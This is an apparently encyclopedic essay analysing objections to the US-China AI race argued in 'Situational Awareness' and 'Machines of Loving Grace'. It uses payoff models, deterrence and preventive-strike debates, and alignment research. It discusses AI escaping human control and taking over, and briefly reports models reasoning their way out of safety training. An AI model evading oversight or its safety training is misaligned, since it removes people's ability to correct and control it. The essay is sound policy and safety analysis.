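# Safety advocates' objections to the race with China in "Situational Awareness" and "Machines of Loving Grace"

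## What did the two essays say about racing China?

Two essays published in 2024 argued that democracies must reach very powerful artificial intelligence before China does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom the AI company OpenAI had just dismissed, made the case in "Situational Awareness" in June. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, made it much more briefly in "Machines of Loving Grace" in October. Both men thought such AI might be only a few years away, and both took seriously the chance that it would end in disaster.

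Some of the essays' sharpest critics agreed with them on both points. These critics were safety advocates, who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and argue publicly for limits on building it. They objected to describing AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), called the contest a "suicide race".

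### The authors and their vocabulary

Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when he released *Situational Awareness* (2024) on 4 June. He had graduated top of his class at Columbia University at 19, according to the encyclopedia entry *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, and joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Trent Kannegieter (2024), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, called the essay a "book-sized manuscript". The title refers to the few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, who he thought understood what was coming. He wrote as one of them and scolded them for ignoring national security, though much of what he asked for would need the US government to act. That September he founded an AI investment firm, also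 called Situational Awareness.

Amodei trained as a biophysicist and was vice president of research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the e-Discovery Team blog. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he addresses general readers, especially those who have concluded from his warnings that he is a pessimist. He wants to describe what the world might look like if AI goes well, without the science-fiction tone that he thinks puts most people off. He admits that the head of an AI company can sound like a propagandist when praising AI.

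Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. In his chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner describes it as models that work alongside experts as coworkers, and he thought its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Amodei finds the term vague and full of hype, so he writes "powerful AI" instead, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thought it could come as early as 2026.

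Superintelligence is a step further. It means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. People worry most about reaching it through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve by doing the research that makes better AI systems. I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms had been making AI training more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 100,000 times over a decade. Once AI can do the research, a company could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers. He acknowledges that they would be short of computing power for experiments and so would not work a million times faster than today's few hundred. But they would need to be only ten times faster to make a decade of progress in a year.

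In a footnote, Amodei says he too expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because experiments, hardware and human institutions will limit the pace. This disagreement matters for the race because the faster AI improves itself, the more a few months' head start is worth.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the problem, explains in *Superalignment* why he considers it unsolved. Companies train their models largely by having people rate the answers, but a rater who can't understand a million lines of machine-written code can't tell whether it hides a back door. If alignment fails badly enough, humans will no longer be able to correct or stop the AI systems they built, which is called loss of control.

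Export controls are American and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of these chips, so both authors care who can buy them.

### Aschenbrenner's case, step by step

In "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter of Situational Awareness on China, Aschenbrenner first claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have an advantage large enough to overpower every rival, including one with nuclear weapons.

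Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed that army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year would bring ten or more years' worth of technological progress, so a country two or three years ahead would have an advantage like the coalition's over Iraq.

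Iraq had no nuclear weapons and China does, so the Gulf War supports only part of the claim. For the rest, Aschenbrenner relies on technologies nobody had built. Improved sensors would find the quietest missile submarines, drones the size of mice would slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He concedes that no one knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress, but he thinks his conclusion doesn't depend on "godlike" technology. He adds that a lead of only months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

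He also expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous", because other countries would have reason to attack the data centres of a country that was about to make their weapons useless.

In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese language models as equal to those of second-tier American laboratories. He did not think China had produced any of the key breakthroughs of recent years, but he saw a clear path for it to catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.

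Aschenbrenner wrote that China could already manufacture chips at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and estimated that Huawei's equivalent cost two to three times as much for the same performance. He argued that even this gap overstated China's disadvantage, because making the chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre. He expected electricity to be scarcer than chips. The largest American training cluster of the decade would, he predicted, cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts, and China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the entire United States has.

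Aschenbrenner also thought that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal their lead in algorithms. He thought that in a few years this lead might be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. Some people doubt that stolen algorithms are much use without the tacit know-how of the engineers who wrote them. He answers that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs and that the remaining secrets would fit into an hour's phone call. A spy could gain even more by copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. China would then have the automated researcher and could start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with less caution.

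This is an argument that China could race. Aschenbrenner has less evidence that it would. He expects the same leaps in capability to make both Washington and the Chinese Communist Party take AI seriously. He concedes that the Chinese government might be incompetent, or might stifle AI with regulation because it feels threatened, and he says he does not know the party's intentions. He advises planning as if a full Chinese effort were coming. That may be prudent, but it is an assumption about what China will do, and he points to no such programme under way in 2024.

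Aschenbrenner thinks that if China won, the loss could be permanent. Every past dictator has depended on soldiers and policemen who might one day refuse an order, but a ruler with obedient robots and near-perfect lie detection would not need them. He prefers the democracies because, he says, he does not know what the right values are and so wants a system that can correct its mistakes.

Aschenbrenner's argument differs from the usual hawkish case because he makes winning a condition of safety. He writes that controlling superhuman systems may require pausing for perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or diverting a large share of computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead can pause for six months and still lead by eighteen. With a lead of two months, it has no time to spare, and he predicts that it would race on regardless. He calls the larger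 margin a healthy lead and speaks of being able to "cash in" parts of it.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope that the United States and China will agree to slow down through a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasons that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also want to have it first. He thinks the deeper problem is breakout, which means secretly or suddenly leaving an arms-control agreement to seize an advantage. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more would gain little. If no country had nuclear weapons, a cheat who built a few would dominate everyone, and he thinks an AI treaty would create a similar situation. He cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as a case where disarmament made a fast-changing situation less stable, and suggests that the climate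 treaties have also gone poorly.

He does hedge this, speaking of slim odds and of "the early phase around superintelligence". His case against a treaty also depends heavily on his case about military power, because cheating is irresistible only if a few months' lead is decisive. If it takes longer than that to turn better AI into an unbeatable military, the other side has time to notice and respond.

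Aschenbrenner would negotiate with China and other American adversaries, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the dangerous technology. He thinks they would agree because they would know they had lost, and that the offer would make them less likely to try something desperate.

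### The government project and "AGI realism"

In the following chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will run some form of its own AGI project, as it ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. He insists that this is mainly a forecast. He compares the change he expects to the spring of 2020, when officials went within weeks from dismissing Covid to spending trillions of dollars on it.

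Aschenbrenner does not expect outright nationalisation. The laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with the core research team of a few hundred people moved to a secure site. He also plainly thinks some such project is needed, because in his view no private company could keep out Chinese spies and no chief executive should personally command what he regards as the most powerful weapon ever made. He does not trust competing companies to slow down when safety requires it. He would like the Senate to confirm the key officials, because Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project and he thinks that should not happen again.

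He also proposes that an inner circle of democracies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, develop superintelligence together. The model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact between Churchill and Roosevelt on the atomic bomb. A wider group, explicitly including non-democracies, would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for the civilian benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them. He models this arrangement on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, and on the later non-proliferation treaty.

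The closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, calls the essay's outlook "AGI realism". It holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". Aschenbrenner concludes from the second tenet that the United States cannot simply pause, which is the conclusion safety advocates most dislike. He contrasts AGI realism with the views of two camps. He credits the "doomers" with foresight but accuses them of making naive proposals and ignoring the authoritarian threat. He thinks the "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance faster, do not really believe in AGI.

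### Amodei's three paragraphs

*Machines of Loving Grace* devotes about 350 of its roughly 14,000 words to strategy toward authoritarian rivals, in three paragraphs of the fourth of its five sections. Most of the rest is about curing diseases, treating mental illness, lifting poor countries out of poverty, and what people will do with themselves when machines do the work. Critics' focus on the three paragraphs is still fair, since Amodei, who wrote them, runs one of the companies that would be racing.

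Amodei thinks AI should improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour peace or democracy. It may well help propaganda and surveillance more than either. He recalls that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama announced the final triumph of liberal democracy thirty years ago, and that American policymakers once expected trade to liberalise China. Neither hope came true. He thinks people will have to fight for democracy if it is to prevail.

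His "current guess" at how to do so is an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing the supply chain, "scaling quickly", and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The last of these amounts to export controls. Scaling, in the industry, means training larger models with more computing power, and Tegmark read "scaling quickly" as insiders' code for racing to build AGI. That reading is hard to fault, although Amodei never uses the word "race" or names China in these paragraphs.

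With its advantage, the coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. At the same time, it would offer the benefits of AI, the carrot, to a steadily wider group of countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. He too compares the offer to Atoms for Peace. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the same bargain and giving up the contest.

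If all this worked, "Machines of Loving Grace" says, the result might be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they seemed to have when the Soviet Union dissolved that year. The essay says this would be very difficult and would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to offer incentives and when to apply pressure.

The strategy was not entirely Amodei's own. He explains in a footnote that "entente" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute long associated with defence policy, and that the paper describes roughly the same plan.

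### Where the two part company

The essays differ sharply in tone. Aschenbrenner opens his China chapter with a Churchill quotation calling war the story of the human race, and he declares that "the United States must win". Amodei presents his views as guesses and hopes, and elsewhere in his essay he complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets. The essays also differ over the role of government. Aschenbrenner calls it "insane" to imagine that Washington would let a startup develop superintelligence. Amodei, who runs such a startup, asks for close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments but would leave the companies in private hands.

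The essays also differ in how they treat alignment. Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to it. He does not think misaligned superintelligence is the biggest danger from AI, and he believes researchers can solve the problem by muddling through with the help of AI systems they have learned to trust. But he calls doing so during an intelligence explosion "terrifying", and he lists the international race among the pressures that could make it go wrong. Amodei deliberately leaves the problem out because his essay describes a world in which everything has gone right. He notes in passing that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". The 2024 essay therefore presents the entente strategy without explaining how the coalition would keep control of the AI it built. Amodei took up the risks in a later companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

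The most surprising difference is in what each man would offer Beijing. Although Aschenbrenner talks of struggle, he would guarantee China's rulers that nobody will interfere in their affairs. Amodei gives no such guarantee and wants democracies to provide information channels that autocracies cannot block. He also imagines every dissident carrying an AI adviser as skilled as the activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. A Chinese leader who remembered the fall of the Soviet Communist Party in 1991 might well find Amodei's milder essay the more threatening one.

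### The shared argument in five premises

Together, the two essays make a case for racing China that depends on five claims being true. Neither essay lists them, and Amodei commits to less of the case than Aschenbrenner does.

1. The leader gains a decisive advantage and can control what it builds. Aschenbrenner argues for the first half at length and is optimistic about the second. Amodei claims something weaker, a military superiority that democracies "may be able to" make last, and he assumes control.

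2. China will race whatever America does. Aschenbrenner treats this as the safe assumption for planning. Amodei takes it for granted that there are adversaries who will compete until they are outmatched.

3. A lead buys time for safety. This is Aschenbrenner's healthy lead. Amodei does not make the point in his 2024 essay, where the purpose of the lead is to protect democracy.

4. A treaty made before victory would not hold. Aschenbrenner says so directly, because of breakout. Amodei does not discuss a treaty, but in his plan too the adversaries come to terms only when they face a superior foe.

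5. Democracies would use victory well. Aschenbrenner writes of a "terrible temptation" to abuse such power and puts his trust in constitutional checks and in allies. Amodei trusts the coalition to share the benefits widely and to choose wisely between carrot and stick.

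## Can anyone win a race to build something no one can control?

Advocates of racing assume that whoever finishes first will control what it has built. Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* that the winner very probably won't. Without comparing American values to Chinese ones, he objects that the entente strategy would fail the United States too, because machines would end up in charge of both countries.

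### The suicide race

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the AI race a suicide race because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

Forecasts of AGI had been moving closer for years. Tegmark recalls that a decade earlier most AI researchers thought something like GPT-4 was decades away, and that by October 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus put a weak form of AGI at 2027. His argument doesn't depend on a particular date, though, and would still hold if AGI took twenty years and learning to control it took thirty.

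He sees two ways to make such a system safe. Engineers could find a technique for controlling something much smarter than themselves, perhaps by proving mathematically what it will and won't do. Or they could give it goals that match humanity's and make sure it keeps them as it makes itself far more intelligent. He thinks the field is nowhere near doing either. He complains that most of what companies call alignment trains language models not to say bad things, when the aim should be for them not to want bad things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, databases and other software tools, and in 2024 he thought research on controlling such hybrids barely counted as a field.

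Tegmark's view of what an uncontrolled AGI would do follows Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. To anyone who finds this far-fetched, Tegmark replies that Amodei and Aschenbrenner both accept that it could happen and merely predict that it won't happen to them. He thinks a race makes losing control more likely because each side will cut corners to stay ahead. He concludes that "the only winning move is not to play", a line from a military computer in the film *WarGames*.

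The argument that no one can win the race is weakest where it treats a probable loss of control as certain. Racing would be suicidal if it always ended in loss of control. If that happened one time in five, racing would still be a dreadful gamble, but someone could win, and a government might take the risk if it thought the alternative was bad enough.

### Does anyone have a plan?

Tegmark dared his readers to cite or publish an actual plan for controlling a hybrid AGI. He would assume that any company claiming to have a secret plan was lying, because a company that lost the race would be far better off if the winner knew how to keep control.

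Several commenters answered the challenge. One proposed training the AI on large artificial datasets illustrating human values, before or while it became capable, because an already superhuman system might fool the people grading it. Another wanted AI agents to stop before any action with major consequences, predict the results, and check them against their goals and a written code of ethics. The agent's designers would also repeatedly prompt the underlying language model to act as a cautious, helpful assistant. The aim was an AI that reliably follows instructions, which is easier to achieve than teaching it everything humanity values. That AI could then help align its successors.

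The second commenter had put off writing up the details because explaining how to align such agents means explaining how to build them. That is an honest reason for secrecy, and Tegmark doesn't account for it in his inference about lying companies.

Tegmark answered the dataset proposal by pointing out that it contained no theorems, no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk. He notes that regulators won't approve a nuclear reactor unless its risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year, and he thinks it would be crazy to ask less of AGI. His critic replied that such proofs are out of reach, since no one can list everything a system might do in the world, and that several imperfect safeguards could together give enough confidence. The critic was open to a rule that developers must put the chance of their AI ending the world below 1%. That limit is still ten thousand times the yearly meltdown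 risk Tegmark quotes, and the accident would be much worse.

Two years on, AI has advanced faster than the means of controlling it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI, as an ordinary user, to train a language model from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, with no other help from him, and then began improving the result, though the new model was small and not very good. Leading models had also developed several new kinds of safety failure in two years, and Conitzer isn't sure that anyone had clearly anticipated them. He mentions hacking incidents and a finding by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach that models can reason their way out of their safety training after further training on harmless material.

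In October 2026, Conitzer also joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit. The group filled a spreadsheet with conditions under which it would make sense to let AI start improving itself without limit. Some members wanted better cybersecurity first, others wanted a deep understanding of alignment, and one condition was that the AI must not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions differed because people were imagining quite different outcomes.

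Aschenbrenner's hope of muddling through depends on AI systems that help with alignment research, and by 2026 this had become a popular plan in and around the leading companies. Conitzer welcomes the help but doubts that people can hand over all of the research. The AI that took it over would be the last thing humans aligned, so they would have to align it correctly unaided. His impression is that even the plan's supporters don't feel ready.

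All this favours Tegmark's view of which will come first, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. The failures Conitzer lists occurred in models that researchers could still study, and they are better evidence that people predict AI behaviour badly than that a superintelligence must escape. Safety advocates disagree about what to do in the meantime. Tegmark complained in a later post, quoted in *which side of the ai safety community are you in*, that they had increasingly split into two camps, one of which wanted to race to superintelligence "safely".

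### Permanent dictatorship or loss of control?

One commenter on The Hopium Wars thought the real disagreement was over how likely each danger is. The commenter noted that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe between 5 and 25%, and guessed that he puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75%. Someone with those estimates would naturally worry more about China than about AI itself.

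Another reader replied with a formula:

P(authoritarianism) = P(authoritarianism given control) × P(control)

A dictator can rule through AI only if someone can control the AI. Suppose two people agree that, if humans keep control, the chance of permanent dictatorship is 75%. One is 95% confident that humans will keep control, and so puts the overall chance of dictatorship at 71% and of losing control at 5%. The other is only 10% confident, and so puts the chance of dictatorship at 7.5% and of losing control at 90%. They could argue about China without noticing that they actually disagree about an engineering question, which is whether humans can keep control of AI.

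Tegmark replied that even people who fear dictatorship far more than extinction shouldn't build AGI without a convincing way to control it. He argued that the two powers could keep developing AI they do control and keep deterring each other with nuclear weapons. That answer works if China also holds back. If it doesn't, another commenter pointed out, racing could be the best choice for someone who fears dictatorship that much, even if an AI takeover was highly likely.

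### When holding back pays

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a state scores +10 if it wins and keeps control of its AI, and −10 if its rival does. If control fails, everyone scores −100. If both sides hold back, each scores 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Let *p* be the chance that control fails, and assume for now that it is the same whoever races.

A state that races alone scores +10 if the AI stays under control and −100 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of losing control, the state's expected score is 10 − 110*p*, which is higher than the 0 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

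| | Average score | At 5% risk | At 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | 10 − 110*p* | +4.5 | −12 |
| Both race | −100*p* | −5 | −20 |
| Only the rival races | −10 − 90*p* | −14.5 | −28 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. At 20% it is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each state will hold back if it expects the other to, but will race if it expects the other to race.

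*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post that a philosophy teacher published in August 2026, uses nearly the same model and shows that the crossover point depends only on how good winning is and how bad loss of control is, not on the odds of winning or how bad it would be to lose to China. Greater fear of a Chinese victory therefore can't turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. The post adds that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. With the scores used here, 10% is just above the crossover point.

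But fear of defeat matters a great deal once the rival is already racing. At 20% risk, staying out scores −28. Joining scores −25 if the extra haste raises the risk to 25%, and −30 if the risk rises to 30%, so joining is better only if the risk stays below 28%. If defeat scores −50 instead of −10, as it might for someone who dreads permanent dictatorship, joining is better until the risk reaches 50%.

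So danger alone doesn't prove that a state should stay out of the race. The state also needs to know whether its rival will race anyway, and how much its own entry would add to the danger. Tegmark tends to skip over these questions. He told his commenters that the United States and China would each hold back out of national self-interest, without needing an agreement, because neither gains by disempowering itself. In this example, holding back is in the interest of a state facing a determined rival only if its own entry would push the risk above 28%.

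Conitzer's paper considers how much danger a second project adds. He gives self-improving AI a benefit of 1 to whoever starts it and an expected damage of 1.5 to both sides. If two projects do twice the damage of one, neither side should start, whatever the other does. If two are no more dangerous than one, a side whose rival has already started might as well start too. He illustrates this with two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may have extremely flammable walls. If the walls are flammable, one candle burns the whole house down, so a tenant whose neighbour has already lit one gains nothing by not lighting another. Conitzer finds it crazy that two people would end up in this situation, and suggests they might do so out of habit, having always lit smaller candles safely.

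Which case is closer to the truth depends on why control would fail. If all known methods share one hidden flaw, a second project adds little danger. If each project has an independent 20% risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 36%, well above the break-even point. If the first superintelligence can stop any later one, as the August 2026 post assumes, only the winner's safety matters, and a second project does harm mainly by making the winner hurry.

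*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence for this hurrying. In its experiment, falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. Two players who always played safe could expect 59 points each. Two who never did could expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster, so they did worse than safe players once the risk of disaster passed about 13%. In any single round, though, the unsafe move still earned more points. It is unclear how far governments would behave like the players of an idealised game.

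*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller model. Two of its authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, a figure based on the authors' own reading of surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if the winner paused. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first. The thresholds here are for two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, both fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, with defeat scored as zero. By the model's formulas, a mutual pause becomes stable once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But a state whose rival is racing should pause only if loss of control is nearly nine times as bad. Between those figures, a state should pause only if it trusts its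 rival to pause too.

Both thresholds fall when there is more doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all, to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the model's measure of uncertainty doubles. When one state is well ahead, it is also possible that the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The model also assumes that both sides consider catastrophe equally bad, which may not be true of real governments. Still, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a set of game models from RAND, also reaches the model's main conclusion, that adding the danger of catastrophe to the race can create conditions for cooperation.

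### The trap in the argument for racing

The discussion so far has treated the size of the prize and the size of the risk as independent. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that they rise together. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. They grant the racers' two main assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this, act rationally, and care above all about their own survival.

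A decisive advantage, one that leaves every rival helpless, requires the leader's AI to improve extremely fast. If it improved gradually, other states would see the leader pulling away and would have time to copy it or interfere. But fast improvement would also give researchers the least time to work out new methods of control, just when the old methods would be most likely to fail. Failure would also be worse, because an AI that escaped control could by definition defeat the armed forces of a great power. In the payoff example, a government therefore can't raise the +10 without also raising *p*.

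War is the more immediate danger. If superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have good reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence and to attack before it was finished. Aschenbrenner himself foresaw the temptation to strike first, so he would find it hard to reject this premise. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. America might keep the project secret, but this is unlikely because the project needs enormous data centres and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold back because it thinks it can win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare any time for safety.

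If Chinese spies can steal the research, America loses its lead, but if they can't, China has more reason to bomb the data centres. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, and that any non-negligible chance of these disasters makes both governments prefer mutual restraint. That claim is stronger than the payoff example supports, since the risk there had to pass 9%. The difference comes from their assumption that states care only about survival. Such a state gains almost nothing by beating a rival who isn't racing, so even a small risk outweighs the gain. Amodei's coalition also wants to spread democracy, and might accept some danger to do so.

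Katzke and Futerman admit that even a state of the kind they describe could choose to race. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government regards Chinese supremacy as no better than extinction, it will go ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when his colleagues feared that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government that disagreed with Compton would still have enough reason to cooperate if it became confident that the chance of China going ahead was below 10%.

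The arguments above assume that the racers would gain the decisive advantage they expect. Mateusz, who wrote *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025) for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that they would. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still didn't get the governments it wanted, and China is a much harder opponent. If its lead fell short of total dominance, the United States would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and waiting for it to catch up. It chose to wait when it faced much the same choice over the Soviet Union in the 1950s.

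In a 2026 post that Conitzer quotes, Anthropic also casts doubt on a sudden leap in power and, like Amodei, expects other bottlenecks to set the pace. If that is right, the prize in the race is smaller than Aschenbrenner thought. China would then have less reason to start a war over it, and safety researchers would probably have more time.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would step in long before anyone built superintelligence. If the state building it lost control, everyone's survival would be at stake, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Other states will therefore disable the project if they can. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured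 destruction. It argues that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation.

This might restrain both governments. Each would know that rushing to build superintelligence would invite sabotage, so neither would try it. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), saboteurs could begin with cyberattacks or by corrupting a model, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or chip supplies. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and act to stop it.

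Both conditions could fail. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum like that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But they worry that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which they call dangerously unstable. Mateusz doubts that hacking would work even now. The usual precedent, the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years of preparation and a great deal of intelligence about its target. China has more and better-trained engineers than Iran, and strong reasons to guard its AI projects closely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to the MAIM proposal, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

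Nobody knows how leaders would react to the prospect of a rival's AGI. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether it might tempt states into war, to secure the advantage or deny it to others. A RAND abstract on the same question, which an Argentine defence university posted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make an early attack look more urgent, or might make leaders unwilling to risk a war over something so vague.

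In September 2026 the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, attributed a proposal for such strikes to the Center for a New American Security in Washington. The stated purpose was to stop China from reaching AGI first, and according to the entry many people called the idea reckless. Chinese planners can use the same reasoning to justify strikes on American data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to give up on winning and concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course the technology takes.

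### Who would hold the power at home?

Suppose the United States wins the race without being attacked, and the AI obeys. Both essays trust democracies to use that victory well, but it is not obvious that a democracy would control the superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controls it, whether a company, a project leader or some part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier.

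Aschenbrenner fears a dictator with obedient robots, but the robots would be just as obedient to Washington. Katzke and Futerman therefore want a superintelligence that would refuse unlawful orders, as a good soldier should. Building one would take lawyers, political thinkers and public scrutiny as well as engineers, whereas a race means working fast and in secret. They also suspect that no set of checks could contain so much power. If so, the best anyone could hope for would be an enlightened despot.

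Tegmark's commenters had the same worry. One said that if the president had ultimate control of the AI, the country would stay a democracy only as long as the president wished. This person sometimes joked about handing the AI to Switzerland, but didn't trust Swiss officials with that much power either. Another saw no reason to assume that the Americans were the good guys, and thought the United States was more violent and reckless abroad than China. A defender of the American side answered that in a working democracy public opinion would help decide how AGI was used, and that a winner would lose almost nothing by sharing the benefits and would make many friends. But this person was not sure that the United States would remain a democracy.

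Aschenbrenner has a partial answer in the constitutional checks he trusts, since checks that might fail are better than none. An American victory could end badly for democracy and still be a better bet than a Chinese one. But the risk of despotism at home makes victory worth less. If, in the earlier payoff example, victory has a one-in-four chance of ending in despotism at home, which Americans would find as bad as defeat, the controlled win is worth +5 instead of +10. Racing alone then beats mutual restraint only if the risk of losing control is below 1/21, or about 5%. If the chance of despotism is one in two, the win is worth nothing, and no risk of losing control is worth taking for it. But if China is racing at 20% risk, America would do better to race too, even if victory were worth nothing to it, provided that its entry kept the risk below about 24%.

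## Can calling AI development a race bring the race about?

In a trust dilemma, each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Safety advocates therefore worry that if enough influential people say a race is under way, they may persuade both governments to start one.

### How a false belief comes true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank can repay everyone at once. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no effect on the comet. Merton also mentioned two nations that believe war is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive"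 moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles help to cause the war, which those who predicted it then cite as proof that they were right all along.

This is narrower than the everyday meaning. A false belief with terrible results is self-fulfilling only if the results match the belief. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, doesn't require the belief to be false at the outset, since there may be no fact of the matter yet. If police charge an unruly crowd and it fights back, nobody can say for sure whether the crowd was violent beforehand. The test is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened and think their belief merely reflected reality. So the accusation can hold even if China was not indifferent to superintelligence in 2024, as long as China would have held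 back if Washington had expected it to.

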